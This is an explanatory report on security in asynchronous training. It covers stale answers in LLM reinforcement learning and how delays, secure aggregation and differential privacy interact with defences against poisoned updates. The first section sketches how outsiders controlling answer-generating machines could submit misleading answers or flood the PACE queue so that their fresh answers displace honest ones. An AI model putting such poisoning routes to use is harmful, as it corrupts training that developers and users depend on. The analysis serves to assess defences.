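### Stale answers in reinforcement learning

After this first stage, developers often improve a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that this training increasingly runs asynchronously. Some machines keep writing answers while others update the model, so an update may use answers written by an older version of the model.

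The trainer computes a fresh gradient from these old answers. Defences such as Kardam and AFLGuard check the gradients that workers send, but here the workers send answers.

In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026), asynchronous training cut the average time per update from 97 to 26 seconds, but the average score on six mathematics tests fell from 41.1% to 36.3%. The paper also varied the maximum age of the answers, and training improved most slowly when they could be up to eight versions old. *GAC* (2026) tested staleness from 4 to 32, and a standard training method collapsed at 32. *DORA* (2026) lets the operator set the maximum staleness. These experimental settings do not show how stale answers are in commercial training.

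The developer normally controls the machines that generate the answers. However, *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) describes ECHO-2, a system that spreads this work over machines in different places. Outsiders who controlled some of these machines could submit misleading answers.

They could also flood the queue of answers waiting for the trainer. PACE, the method of Li and colleagues, discards more answers as the queue grows:

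share discarded = (answers waiting − target number) / (answers waiting)

If the target is 100 waiting answers and a flood raises the number to 1,000, PACE is designed to discard 90% of them. It discards the stalest first, so the attacker's fresh answers would tend to displace honest ones that had waited longer. Li and colleagues tested PACE only with honest workers.

### When slow workers hold different data

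The standard tests of defences draw each delay at random, regardless of the client's data, so they can't show what happens when a defence rejects late updates from clients whose data no other client has.

Suppose ten of 100 phones are slow and hold 90% of the examples of a rare dialect, and a filter rejects the stalest 10% of updates. The model loses about 10% of the dialect examples if the delays are random, but 90% if they depend on the phones' real speeds. When the dialect makes up only 1% of all the text, average accuracy barely changes in either case, so the usual measure would not show the loss.

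Meta's figures show a similar effect for the amount of data. Over-selection also discards the slowest updates, about 300 in every 1,300, although it is not a defence against poisoning. The table shows perplexity (lower is better) after one million updates.

| Training method | All phones | Phones in the 99th percentile for data | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, waiting for every phone | 68.4 | 47.8 | 130.6 |
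| Synchronous, discarding the slowest | 73.0 | 73.2 | 18.6 |
| Asynchronous | 57.3 | 38.5 | 18.3 |

Discarding the slowest updates raised average perplexity by only 7%, but that average hides most of the harm to phones with a lot of data. The asynchronous results do not isolate the effect of keeping updates from slow phones, because asynchronous training also changed the model more often.

These measurements don't show that slow phones hold a different kind of text. *Characterizing Impacts of Heterogeneity in Federated Learning upon Large-Scale Smartphone Data* (2020) fed data from real smartphones into a simulator because earlier studies lacked records of how phones take part. A simulator like this that links each phone's speed to its own data would test a defence better than random delays would.

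Reinforcement learning provides more direct evidence that delay and content can be linked. Hard problems often need longer answers, and the model changes more while a machine generates those answers. When Li and colleagues ran a fixed model on a set of problems, the problems it got wrong more often tended to have staler answers. A filter that rejects answers by age alone may therefore remove the hardest problems.

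Li and colleagues tried to avoid losing hard problems by having the filter count the delay from writing an answer less if the updated model still found the text about as likely. The average score was 41.3%, compared with 39.2% when the filter used age alone. In a second experiment, where the model could run code, the scores were 47.9% and 45.8%. The researchers call the loss of hard problems a potential bias, and a two-point difference could have other causes.

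*HeLoCo* (2026) examines training language models on machines of different speeds, where late updates can also reflect different data. Its method weakens or redirects the parts of a late update that disagree with the recent direction of training. This may keep training stable, but it could also reduce what the model learns from data that only the slow machines have.

### The server may not be able to see the updates

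An individual update can reveal private information about the data used to compute it. Secure aggregation protects phone users by giving the server only the sum of many updates, which rules out most of the defences described so far.

For example, suppose three phones have updates of +1, +1 and −59. They add random masks of 7, −3 and 20, and send 8, −2 and −39. The server adds these to get −33, learns that the masks sum to 24, and subtracts to get −57. The total would be the same if all three updates had been −19, so it doesn't reveal that one phone had a much larger update than the others.

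In Papaya, each phone sends its masked update to the server and a 16-byte code to an enclave, which uses the code to recreate the mask. The server receives each update only in masked form and the enclave never receives it, so neither can check it or limit its length. In FedBuff's original design, the enclave receives whole updates and can shorten any that are too long. Shortening them would weaken the −59, but it wouldn't stop an update of normal length that points the wrong way.

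Huba and colleagues chose the 16-byte codes because moving whole updates into an enclave is slow. Moving 100 updates from a 20-megabyte model takes about 650 milliseconds. But their asynchronous run handled a million updates in 18.3 hours, or 100 every 6.6 seconds, so the transfer would have taken about a tenth of the time. Filtering inside an enclave therefore looks possible for small models at that rate, although the checks would add to the time and a hostile operator could still interfere with the enclave's scheduling.

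BASGD could use one secure sum per buffer. With 21 buffers, a median can tolerate ten attackers. If each sum includes 100 phones to protect privacy, the server must collect at least 2,100 updates before it changes the model.

Several protocols make secure aggregation work with delayed updates. *Secure Aggregation for Buffered Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2021) does not need an enclave, because its masks are designed to cancel even if phones started from different versions of the model. *Buffered Asynchronous Secure Aggregation for Cross-Device Federated Learning* (2024) aims to make such protocols more efficient. Del Pozzo, Desreumaux and Gestin (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks*, protect phones from malicious machines that add up the updates, and ensure that updates from late phones still count.

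These protocols protect privacy, but they do not filter out poisoned updates. A limited search found no protocol that does both in asynchronous training.

Differential privacy, which adds random noise during training, gives some protection against both problems. With it, one phone's data can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of about e^ε. At ε = 6, one of the settings Nguyen and colleagues tested, that factor is about 400, so the guarantee alone is weak protection against an attacker.

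Google's new system might avoid the conflict, because its enclaves hold the training data and could check it before use. Daly and colleagues present the system as a way to protect privacy and do not describe such a check. Google publishes the training program for outsiders to verify, so attackers could study any filter in it. But the operator can load some settings and data-processing steps privately, which might keep parts of a filter secret.

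### Has anyone seen such an attack outside the laboratory?

A limited search of research papers, not news reports, found no case of poisoning through stale updates outside the laboratory. Such an attack could easily go unnoticed, because secure aggregation would hide the malicious update from the server, and even a visible one might look like an honest update that arrived late.
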